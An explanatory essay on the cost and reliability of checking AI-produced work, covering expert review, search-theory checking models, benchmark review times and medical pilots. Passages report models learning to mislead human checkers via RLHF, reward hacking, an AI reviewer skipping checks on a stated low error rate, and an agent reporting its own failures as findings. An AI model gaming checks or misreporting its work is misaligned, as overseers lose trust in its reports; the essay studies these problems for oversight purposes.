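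Other consultants and business students scored each recommendation for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive it was, without knowing the right answer. Recommendations written with GPT-4 scored higher even when they were wrong. Among wrong recommendations, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated the gap at about 1.4 to 1.8 points after adjusting for differences between the consultants. A manager who judged recommendations by how well they were argued would therefore have had a less reliable guide when consultants used GPT-4. The graders didn't have to decide whether a recommendation was right, though, so the scores don't show how many wrong ones they would have accepted.

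The experiment shows what can happen when a model is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The results are less bleak than the 19-point drop suggests, because most consultants who used GPT-4 still gave the right recommendation on a case that the researchers expected the model to get wrong. The consultants were also working on the case with the model's help, whereas the accountant was reviewing a finished answer.

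The consultants without AI did best, and they had to work through the interviews themselves. A firm could copy this by having an expert do the task before looking at the machine's answer. That would lose most of the time that automation saves, so it makes sense only for a small sample of the work or for very important decisions.

### Work shaped to pass the check

GPT-4's wrong answers in the consultants' experiment were convincing, but nobody had trained the model to get its answers to that case past a consultant. The problem could be worse when training or selection rewards work for passing a particular check. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects to having AI systems do safety research on the grounds that choosing proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also favours proposals that fool the reviewer. A reply says it's very unclear how big the problem is.

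An example with invented numbers shows why the reviewer might not notice errors that look right. Suppose an accountant catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and an agent makes 50 of each. If its developer then trains it to produce lists that accountants approve, the agent might learn to avoid obvious errors, or it might learn to make errors that are harder to see.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Escaped |
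|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 50 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| **It avoids obvious errors** | 10 | 50 | 19 | 41 |
| **It makes errors harder to see** | 10 | 90 | 27 | 73 |

In both cases the accountant catches far fewer errors than before and may well conclude that the agent has improved. It has improved slightly in one case, but in the other the number of errors the accountant misses has risen by more than half. The accountant could find out which case applies by comparing an audit sample with suppliers' statements.

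Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in small models that are now very old, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People can't rate every answer, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate the human ratings.

In one set of tasks, the model answered questions about a long story, choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. People had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and they could consult the story. The other tasks were programming problems. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

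Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a task-specific reward model, and from 47% to 70% with one built from general preferences. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. After training with the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers on the story questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

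On the programming problems, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because they had noticed that people usually wrote a few simple tests. The model learned to write wrong programs that passed such tests. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on their tests. On the story questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

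In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became impossible to answer from the text. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

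Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the story questions with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and prompts that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and training no longer increased the model's reward while making it less accurate. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests on people. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, but the paper doesn't mention it.

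The result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence that people struggle to catch such wrong answers in three minutes, whatever produced them. The people checking had the full story and still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers.

The study's own flaw is an example of an error that shows only in the process. The paper passed peer review at a leading conference, and reviewers could not have learned from its text that the stories had been shortened. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when their own models kept answering with the same letter, and then read the code. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Claude Fable 5 also found the shortened inputs when asked to look for bugs.

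Other evidence on how readily models learn to game a check is mixed. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward by exploiting weaknesses in the grader instead of doing the task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce it by training models on coding tasks. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for exploits. This suggests that a weak grader doesn't automatically produce a cheating model, at least in training runs of the size the researchers could afford.

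### Displays, time and expertise

A better display can help users catch errors that come from a choice the agent reports but they haven't thought about. In the second web-agent study, two participants found errors by reading the list of assumptions, and several others praised it. Such a list would have helped with the aquarium tickets, because a user who reads that the agent assumed the family lives outside Washington knows at once whether that is true. In the third study, people who caught an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though with so few participants this difference could be chance. These studies don't show that a display helps people find an error the agent has misreported.

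Having an AI reviewer point out specific suspected mistakes might help more. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a bug is much easier to confirm than to find.

More time should help when the evidence is already in front of the checker. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the right answers to the story questions, so people can evidently settle such questions if they read carefully and pool their judgements. But none of these experiments gave some people more time than others to check the same work. Wen and colleagues' programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. Extra time won't expose much if checkers spend it on the kind of test that the model has learned to make its programs pass, just as the accountant would still have got $618,400 after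 adding up the supplier list again.

There isn't enough evidence on expertise to support the case for expert checking. METR's maintainers found functional errors in code that had passed its tests, which shows that experts can catch errors that an automated grader misses. But METR didn't give the same code to less experienced reviewers, so it isn't clear how much expertise was needed to find the errors. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their judges' skill either, which they name as a limitation.

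The consultants' experiment comes closest to comparing experts with novices. Consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to give the right recommendation, and those who had solved a similar case beforehand were about 11 points more likely. These figures combine consultants who used GPT-4 with those who didn't, so they show that skilled people solve more cases, but not whether they are better at resisting a machine's wrong answer. To find that out, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same automated work, containing errors of each kind, and count what each group rejects.

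## When does checking pay for its cost?

An expert who can find an error still has to decide how long to look. Spending ten minutes checking a supplier list is worthwhile if it is likely to save the firm hours of sorting out a wrong payment, but not if the list is almost certainly right. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a small model of this choice, which gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile and the best length for a check.

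### A threshold for checking

The mathematics comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If someone looks steadily for a hidden target and never gets a better idea of where it is, the chance of not having found it yet falls exponentially. Lijo treats checking as this kind of search, with the defect as the target. The model uses four numbers:

- q is the error rate, the share of drafts that contain a defect.
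- k is how many minutes it takes, on average, to find a defect that is there.
- R is how many minutes it takes to repair a defect once the checker has found it.
- c is how many minutes an escaped defect costs whoever has to deal with it later.

If a draft has a defect, a checker who spends t minutes on it will find the defect with probability

1 − e^(−t/k)

When k is 5, this comes to 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. The expected cost of a draft is the time spent checking plus the cost of any defect, found or missed:

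t + q × [R × (1 − e^(−t/k)) + c × e^(−t/k)]

Finding a defect saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking has a chance of roughly q ÷ k of finding one, so it saves about q(c − R) ÷ k minutes. Checking pays if this is more than the minute it costs, which means that the error rate has to be above a threshold:

q > k ÷ (c − R)

Each further minute saves less, because the checker has probably found the defect already if there was one. The checker should stop when another minute would save only a minute, which happens at

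t = k × ln(q ÷ threshold)

Lijo's example has k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the first minute of checking saves nearly 12 minutes, and the best check lasts about 12 minutes. If 1% are wrong, the best check lasts 50 seconds. Below 0.85%, handing the work over unchecked takes less time overall.

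Whether checking is worthwhile depends on whose losses are counted. A firm that bears only a fifth of the harm, as in the earlier example of why firms deploy unchecked work, would put c at 120 minutes instead of 600. Its threshold would be 4.5%, and it would spend 4 minutes checking a draft that warrants 12 when all the harm is counted.

### Why a better model makes checked work faster but not cleaner

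The model has a surprising consequence. As long as the error rate is above the threshold, the share of defects that escape doesn't depend on how good the AI is. These are the results for 1,000 drafts, using the numbers in Lijo's example:

| Error rate | Best check per draft | Defects found | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 17.8 minutes | 292 | 8 |
| **10%** | 12.3 minutes | 92 | 8 |
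| **3%** | 6.3 minutes | 22 | 8 |
| **1%** | 0.8 minutes | 2 | 8 |
| **0.5%** | none | 0 | 5 |

The checker stops once the chance that the draft still has an undetected defect falls to 0.85%. A better model's draft starts closer to that threshold, so the checker finishes sooner but leaves the same chance of a defect. The finished work improves only when the model's error rate drops below the threshold and nobody checks the draft.

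If a firm kept its 12-minute check after the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, only about 1 draft in 1,000 would go out with a defect. But the check would take 11.5 minutes longer per draft than the best check and avoid an average loss of only 4.5 minutes, so the firm would do better to stop earlier. Firms that want cleaner work have to change something other than the AI's error rate, and k is the most useful thing to change. If a tool such as a link from each figure to its source halved k to 2.5 minutes, half as many defects would escape the best check, and at a 10% error rate that check would shrink from 12 minutes to 8. At a 1% error rate it would grow from 50 seconds to about 2 minutes, because a check that finds defects faster is worth continuing for longer.

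The formula also explains why benchmark gains can be a poor guide to the time a firm saves. Each tenfold cut in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time, about 11.5 minutes when k is 5, as long as the error rate stays above the threshold. For work with a threshold below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would save as much checking time as raising it from 90% to 99%, although the gain is only a tenth as large in percentage points.

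### A reviewer given the wrong error rate

So far the checker has known the error rate. Suppose the real rate is 10% but the checker believes it is 1%, and so spends 50 seconds on each draft instead of 12 minutes. Including repairs, this saves about 12 minutes of work per draft. But ten times as many defects escape, and dealing with them takes an average of 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. A checker who instead believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

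Lijo tested the effect of too much optimism on an AI reviewer, since an experimenter can set the real error rate and tell the reviewer a different one. The drafts were short briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The companies had filed their accounts too recently for the figures to be in the models' training data. Each draft was either correct or had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or two swapped digits.

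The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check everything. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% error rate it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked everything. Partial checks would have helped, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

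Lijo then used 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and caught only 3. By the figures in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

The AI reviewer looked up lines less often, but it was no worse at recognising errors. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

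This was a small experiment on one model whose instructions stated its costs, so it doesn't show how people would behave. But it shows a weakness that firms using AI reviewers should test for, because a firm could easily put an outdated or understated error rate into a reviewer's instructions.

### Where the model breaks down

The experiment couldn't test whether better models make checked work faster but not cleaner, because nine lookups were enough to find every error. That claim is still only a prediction, and it depends on Lijo's strong assumptions that each draft has at most one defect, that there are no false alarms, and that repairs always work. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed, but a checker who underestimated the error rate was still never slower and never let fewer errors through. If checkers stop at the first defect they find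 instead of using their full time, slightly more defects escape with a better model (0.77% of drafts at a 10% error rate, compared with 0.60% at 30%).

The model also assumes that a defect is equally easy to find whether defects are common or rare, but people may find rare defects harder to spot. Lijo cites a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner on how people often miss rare items in visual searches. If k doubled from 5 to 10 minutes as defects became rare, the threshold would double to 1.7%, and better automation could then leave more defects in checked work.

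A more serious problem is that the detection curve eventually reaches 100%. Some defects leave no trace in the result, such as the invoice for broken pallets that only the warehouse knew about. Lijo's paper doesn't include the following extension, which is new here. If h is the share of defects that can't be seen in the result, the share of drafts with an escaped defect is

hq + (1 − h)q × e^(−t/k)

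Only the second part shrinks as the checker spends more time. If a fifth of defects are invisible and the error rate is 10%, at least 2% of drafts will go out with a defect however long anyone looks. With Lijo's other numbers, the best check lasts 11 minutes and 2.8% of drafts still go out with a defect, more than three times the share when every defect is visible.

A better AI now makes checked work more accurate only if it makes fewer invisible errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and a fifth of the errors are still invisible, escapes fall from 2.8% to 1.8%. If the rate falls to 4% but only visible errors have become rarer, escapes stay at 2.8%. The best check would then take 4 minutes instead of 11, but the firm would make just as many wrong payments. Another source of evidence, such as a call to the warehouse, would prevent more of them than extra time with the list.

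Firms can answer part of the question without knowing k. They can time the work with and without AI, have someone audit both sets of results, and divide the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task. Lijo calls the result the *break-even defect cost*. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as a defect does less than 600 minutes' worth of damage. For the consultants who used GPT-4 on the case designed to make it fail, the break-even cost was about 48 minutes. Bad advice about which brand to invest in would almost certainly cost a client more than that.

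### How many clean audits it takes

A firm that wants to stop checking needs to know that the error rate is below its threshold. Suppose it audits n randomly chosen drafts and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the firm needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

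Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. Statisticians know this as the *rule of three*, and Lijo credits a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the 0.85% threshold, the exact answer is 352 clean audits. An accountant who needs 20 minutes for each would take about three working weeks.

An AI can be good enough and still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.4%, less than half the threshold, the chance that all 352 drafts are free of defects is only about one in four. If the auditor finds one defect, the firm needs about 560 audits in total to reach the same conclusion.

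The auditor must also be able to find the defects. If audits catch only 80% of them, the firm needs about 440 clean audits. Audits that look only at the result can't rule out defects that don't show up in it, however many the firm does. The audits must also cover the same kind of work by the same version of the model.

Lijo's own experiment included a check that wasn't worth its cost. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. If the briefs count as independent audits, which is a little generous, its error rate was probably below 2.1%. That is under the 4.5% at which a full check became worth its cost, and about 67 clean audits would have been enough to show that. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, took 3.2 times as long, and caught no errors. But the firm would have had no grounds to skip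 the review until someone had audited the drafts.

### What an audit sample can replace

The rule of three helps anyone with more output than they can check, because the number of audits needed doesn't depend on the amount of work. The accountant with a hundred agents gets 800 supplier lists a day and can check 24. If the accountant picks lists at random, 352 audits are as informative about the agents' error rate at 80,000 lists a day as at 800.

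Auditing a sample of lists detects a bad agent much faster than it confirms a good one. If 10% of the lists are wrong, the first day's 24 audits have a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 21%. If all 24 lists are correct, the accountant can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 12%. It would take 15 days of audits without an error to conclude that the rate is probably below the 0.85% threshold, and by then the agents would have produced 12,000 lists.

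So the firm can use a sample instead of a full check to decide whether to keep using the agents and to notice if they get worse. But with an error rate of 10%, 80 of the day's 800 lists contain a defect. The accountant's 24 audits will find two or three of them, and the firm will pay from the other 77 or so unless it holds the whole batch back. A sample is more useful when all the agents run the same script, because fixing the script after one audit finds an error will correct that error in every list.

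Checking samples also does little to guard against rare disasters. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 lists contains a ruinous error, the accountant would need to audit about 30,000 lists and find no such error, which would take about five years. If even one ruinous error in 10,000 lists is too many, the firm needs to limit the damage an error can do, for example by requiring a second approval for any very large payment.

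A sample can also show where to spend checking time. Koopman's rule is to search only where the target is likely enough to be, and to leave every place searched with the same chance of still containing a missed target. Suppose the accountant has four hours to check 50 lists. Half are for new suppliers and have a 10% error rate, and half are for old suppliers and have a 2% error rate. If k is 5 minutes, dividing the time equally lets through an average of 1.15 defects. Spending about 9 minutes on each new supplier's list and less than a minute on each of the others lets through 0.86. The accountant needs both error rates to divide the time this way, and an audit sample can estimate them.

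### What review costs in professional work

The 5 minutes Lijo takes to find a defect is an invented figure. The best-known measurements of how long experts take to judge AI work come from OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* covers 44 well-paid occupations done mostly on computers, including accounting, law, nursing and film editing, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.

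Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their real work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and an expert's finished work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Reviewers checked each task at least three times, and OpenAI released 220 of them publicly.

To grade a model on those 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared its work with the human expert's, without being told which was which. They may sometimes have guessed, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. This outcome check was slow, with each comparison taking more than an hour on average. Each task had nine comparisons, so grading one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about a year's work for one person if graders made them one at a time.

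Even with that much time, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Picking winners by coin toss would score 50%. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which was faster and cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but it agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models. The grader was built on GPT-5, and models tend to favour their own answers. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

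Work that loses a comparison with a human's isn't always defective. When other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. In about 29% of verdicts they called the work bad or worse, including about 3% in which they said it would be catastrophic to use. In 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's work.

### How much time is left after review

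On the public tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version of it. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes to produce one, which makes it 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speed-up for an expert who reviews the model's work and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

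404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

The 0.61 is there because graders preferred GPT-5's work in only 39% of comparisons. If the expert instead asks the model to try again until its work is good enough, the speed-up is 1.39. The older models in the study did worse:

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed-up, no review | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
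| **GPT-4o** | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| **o4-mini** | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| **o3** | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| **GPT-5** | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

An expert would have been slower with GPT-4o than without it, because reviewing its work took more time than the few good results saved. Trying GPT-5 once saves time only if its work is good enough more than 28% of the time, because reviewing the work takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

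These figures are probably too low for GPT-5. An expert can often fix a flawed draft without starting again, and work that graders liked less than an expert's might still be usable. Lijo therefore calculated an upper limit by assuming that every draft was good enough after one review. That gives a speed-up of 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6 times. Even with a model that produced perfect work instantly, the speed-up would be only 3.7 times if experts kept reviewing everything at the same pace.

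Both calculations assume that the reviewer never misses a defect, and neither includes the harm from a catastrophic mistake. A small speed-up could still be worth having where errors do little harm, even if a much larger one would not be worth the risk in other work. The average over 44 occupations hides this difference. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who released a rival benchmark called GDPx, object to GDPval's choice of fields for another reason. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that anyone tracking the best models should test them in the fields where they will matter most, such as chip design and biology, rather than choose fields by their share of GDP.

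### Results from newer models

These speed-ups are all for models from 2025 or earlier. In a 2026 update on *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with industry experts, up from 47.6% for the best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates may not be comparable with the 74%, because GDPval can also be run with an automated grader.

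If a tie counts as good enough and all the times stay the same as for GPT-5, trying a model once would make an expert 1.8 times as fast when the model's work is good enough 74% of the time, and 2.3 times as fast when it is good enough 85% of the time. Review would take half of the expert's remaining time in the first case and more than 60% in the second, compared with 30% for GPT-5. As models improve, checking takes a larger share of the remaining time, so faster review becomes more valuable than further gains in the model's quality.

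Progress on these tasks hasn't been entirely steady since. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and scores models on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players by their results against each other. In September it found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would be expected to lose about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, so it may have scored lower simply because it did less work. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cover many kinds of professional work but don't include GDPval.

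A reviewer can also prefer a model's work to an expert's and still not accept it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their results if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, which a reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have believed.

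Epoch's results probably differ from GDPval's partly because the models were given different amounts of context. GDPval's requests include the context an expert would need, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather the context itself, as an employee would. GDPval's speed-ups also don't include the time an expert would spend writing a complete request.

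Epoch has partly handed over the making of basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That is far less reliable than a 0.85% error rate, but it is good enough because someone who knows what the chart should look like can usually spot a bad one in seconds and ask for another.

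## Medicine and driving, where results can be counted later

It can take weeks to learn whether a prescription worked, and two years to learn that a radiologist missed a cancer on a mammogram. But when a machine handles thousands of similar cases, people can later count how many turned out well, without having to judge every case at the time.

Domain experts' work then shifts to deciding what to count, investigating the failures, and saying when the machine may work with less supervision. Deciding what to count is hard because some mistakes may go unreported. The accountant with the two ledgers could count the suppliers who ring to say they haven't been paid. That count would include the cleaning company, but the haulier, who was paid twice, might never mention it.

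Counting results works best when there are many similar cases and people agree on what a good outcome is. It also requires a comparison, since some patients get better without treatment. The harm done while the results come in has to be tolerable, and the system mustn't change so fast that the results apply only to a version nobody uses any more. Prescribing, breast screening and driving meet these conditions to very different degrees.

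### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI system on the public. In autumn 2026 it did so for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision will loosen over the year-long pilot:

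| Stage | What a physician does | What happens to a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage, 100 patients** | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | The physician can stop it |
| **Second stage, 500 patients** | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the app has issued them | The patient may have started the treatment, but the physician can correct it |
| **Third stage** | Reviews a sample every week | Probably nothing, unless it is in the sample or the patient complains |

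At first the physician prevents errors, but by the end mostly estimates how common they are. That is easier to accept for acne than for most of medicine. The app prescribes only treatments that go on the skin, doesn't take severe cases, and chooses only from treatment plans that people approved in advance. A patient who uses the wrong cream for a day will probably come to little harm, whereas a day on the wrong dose of insulin could be fatal.

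The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm. This gives the company more reason to look for errors than a firm has when other people bear most of the losses. The state can't waive federal rules, though. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review before launch.

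An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows that loosening expert checking can be contentious. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately.

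State officials refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer to the worry that patients were already in danger, but it doesn't show that the later stages will be safe. The officials wrote that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before physicians move to reviewing renewals afterwards. They didn't say what error rate would count as safe, so it is hard for the board or anyone else to tell whether the system has met that standard.

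### What 500 clean reviews would show

Suppose physicians review 500 of Nolla's prescriptions and find no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate is then probably below 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. After the first 100 reviews, they could conclude only that it was probably below 3%.

The physicians are unlikely to review 500 cases without finding an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. A 4% disagreement rate would mean about 20 disagreements in 500 reviews, and somebody would have to decide which are errors and which are choices between two acceptable treatments. If two of the 20 are errors, the physicians can rule out only an error rate above about 1.3%.

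In the refill pilot, reviewers analyse each disagreement between the system and the physician and score how much risk it posed. Hooper Lundy, a law firm that wrote about the board dispute, notes that the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

Even if nobody disputes any of 500 prescriptions, some of the patients may not have got better. If the photographs show rosacea that looks like acne, a physician who reviews the same photographs may well approve the same wrong treatment. A patient may also not have mentioned a pregnancy, which can rule out some acne treatments. Such errors don't show in the result, like the broken pallets that only the warehouse knew about. Physicians who see the system's choice before making their own may also lean towards it, so a high rate of agreement could partly reflect over-reliance.

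The state invited the medical board to look at how often physicians agree with the refill system and how often it passes a case to a physician. Those figures can give early warning of trouble, but they don't measure patients' health. The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* lists some measures that come closer, including safety outcomes and whether patients keep up with their medication.

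For acne, Nolla could ask patients for new photographs after three months and have dermatologists rate them without knowing who had prescribed the treatment. The dermatologists would also need photographs of similar patients whom doctors had treated as usual, because acne comes and goes on its own. ASCO AI in Oncology's account of the pilot doesn't mention a comparison group. Without one, the pilot could show that physicians rarely object to the prescriptions, but not that patients do as well as they would with a doctor.

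Utah may soon write some of these distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the state posted on 24 November. Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has looked at the individual patient's result before the patient receives it. A system is "directive" if it acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the result. It is "autonomous" if it diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

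By that definition, only Nolla's first 100 patients get a meaningful review. The definition makes sense for protecting individual patients, since a weekly sample can't do that. But a state that wants to know whether the system works would probably learn more from checking 500 patients' skin three months later than from 5,000 approvals in advance.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

The evidence on breast screening is much better, because Swedish researchers ran a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The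 software also supported the radiologists' own decisions, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Random assignment made the two groups alike on average, so the researchers could compare the number of cancers in each without having to decide whether the software had helped with any particular mammogram.

They also checked partway through that the software wasn't doing harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the aim at that stage was to check that detection hadn't declined. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

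Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Together with the trial's earlier report on detection, they give this comparison:

| | Two radiologists | Software and one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| **Sensitivity** | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

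*Interval cancers* cause symptoms after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists did 44% less reading with the software.

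That is a very good result for a health service short of radiologists. Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial supports dropping the second reader for most women, but not letting the software work alone. The trial also does not show whether radiologists will stay as good at reading mammograms if they read far fewer of them for years.

### What interval cancers can reveal

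Interval cancers make up around 30% of the cancers in women who attend screening, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. They tend to be aggressive, and they are useful for checking because they are found without anyone rereading the old mammograms.

The interval cancer rate in MASAI was 12% lower with the software, but this could easily have been chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial narrowly ruled out a rise of 20% or more, as the researchers had designed it to do. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall. Even in a trial of 106,000 women, then, an outcome can be too rare to show whether a new way of working is better, although the trial can still show that it isn't much worse.

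Not every interval cancer results from a mistake, either. Some grow so fast that they weren't visible at the screening, and others don't show on mammograms at all. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). The other 82 showed nothing that a radiologist could have been expected to spot.

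This kind of investigation needs experts, and it can change what the count means. If 31% of the interval cancers in MASAI's control group were also misses, and the whole 12% fall came from these, then radiologists with the software missed nearly 40% fewer visible cancers. That large improvement would appear in the total as a small one that could be due to chance.

Like the accountant's count of complaints, this count picks up only one kind of error. With the software, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden until then. Some would have become harder to treat in the meantime, but others might never have caused any trouble. Doctors call finding these harmless cancers *overdiagnosis*. When a woman has surgery for one, nobody reports the error,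 as with the haulier who was paid twice. Overdiagnosis can't be detected from sensitivity, which would have gone up even if all the extra cancers had been harmless.

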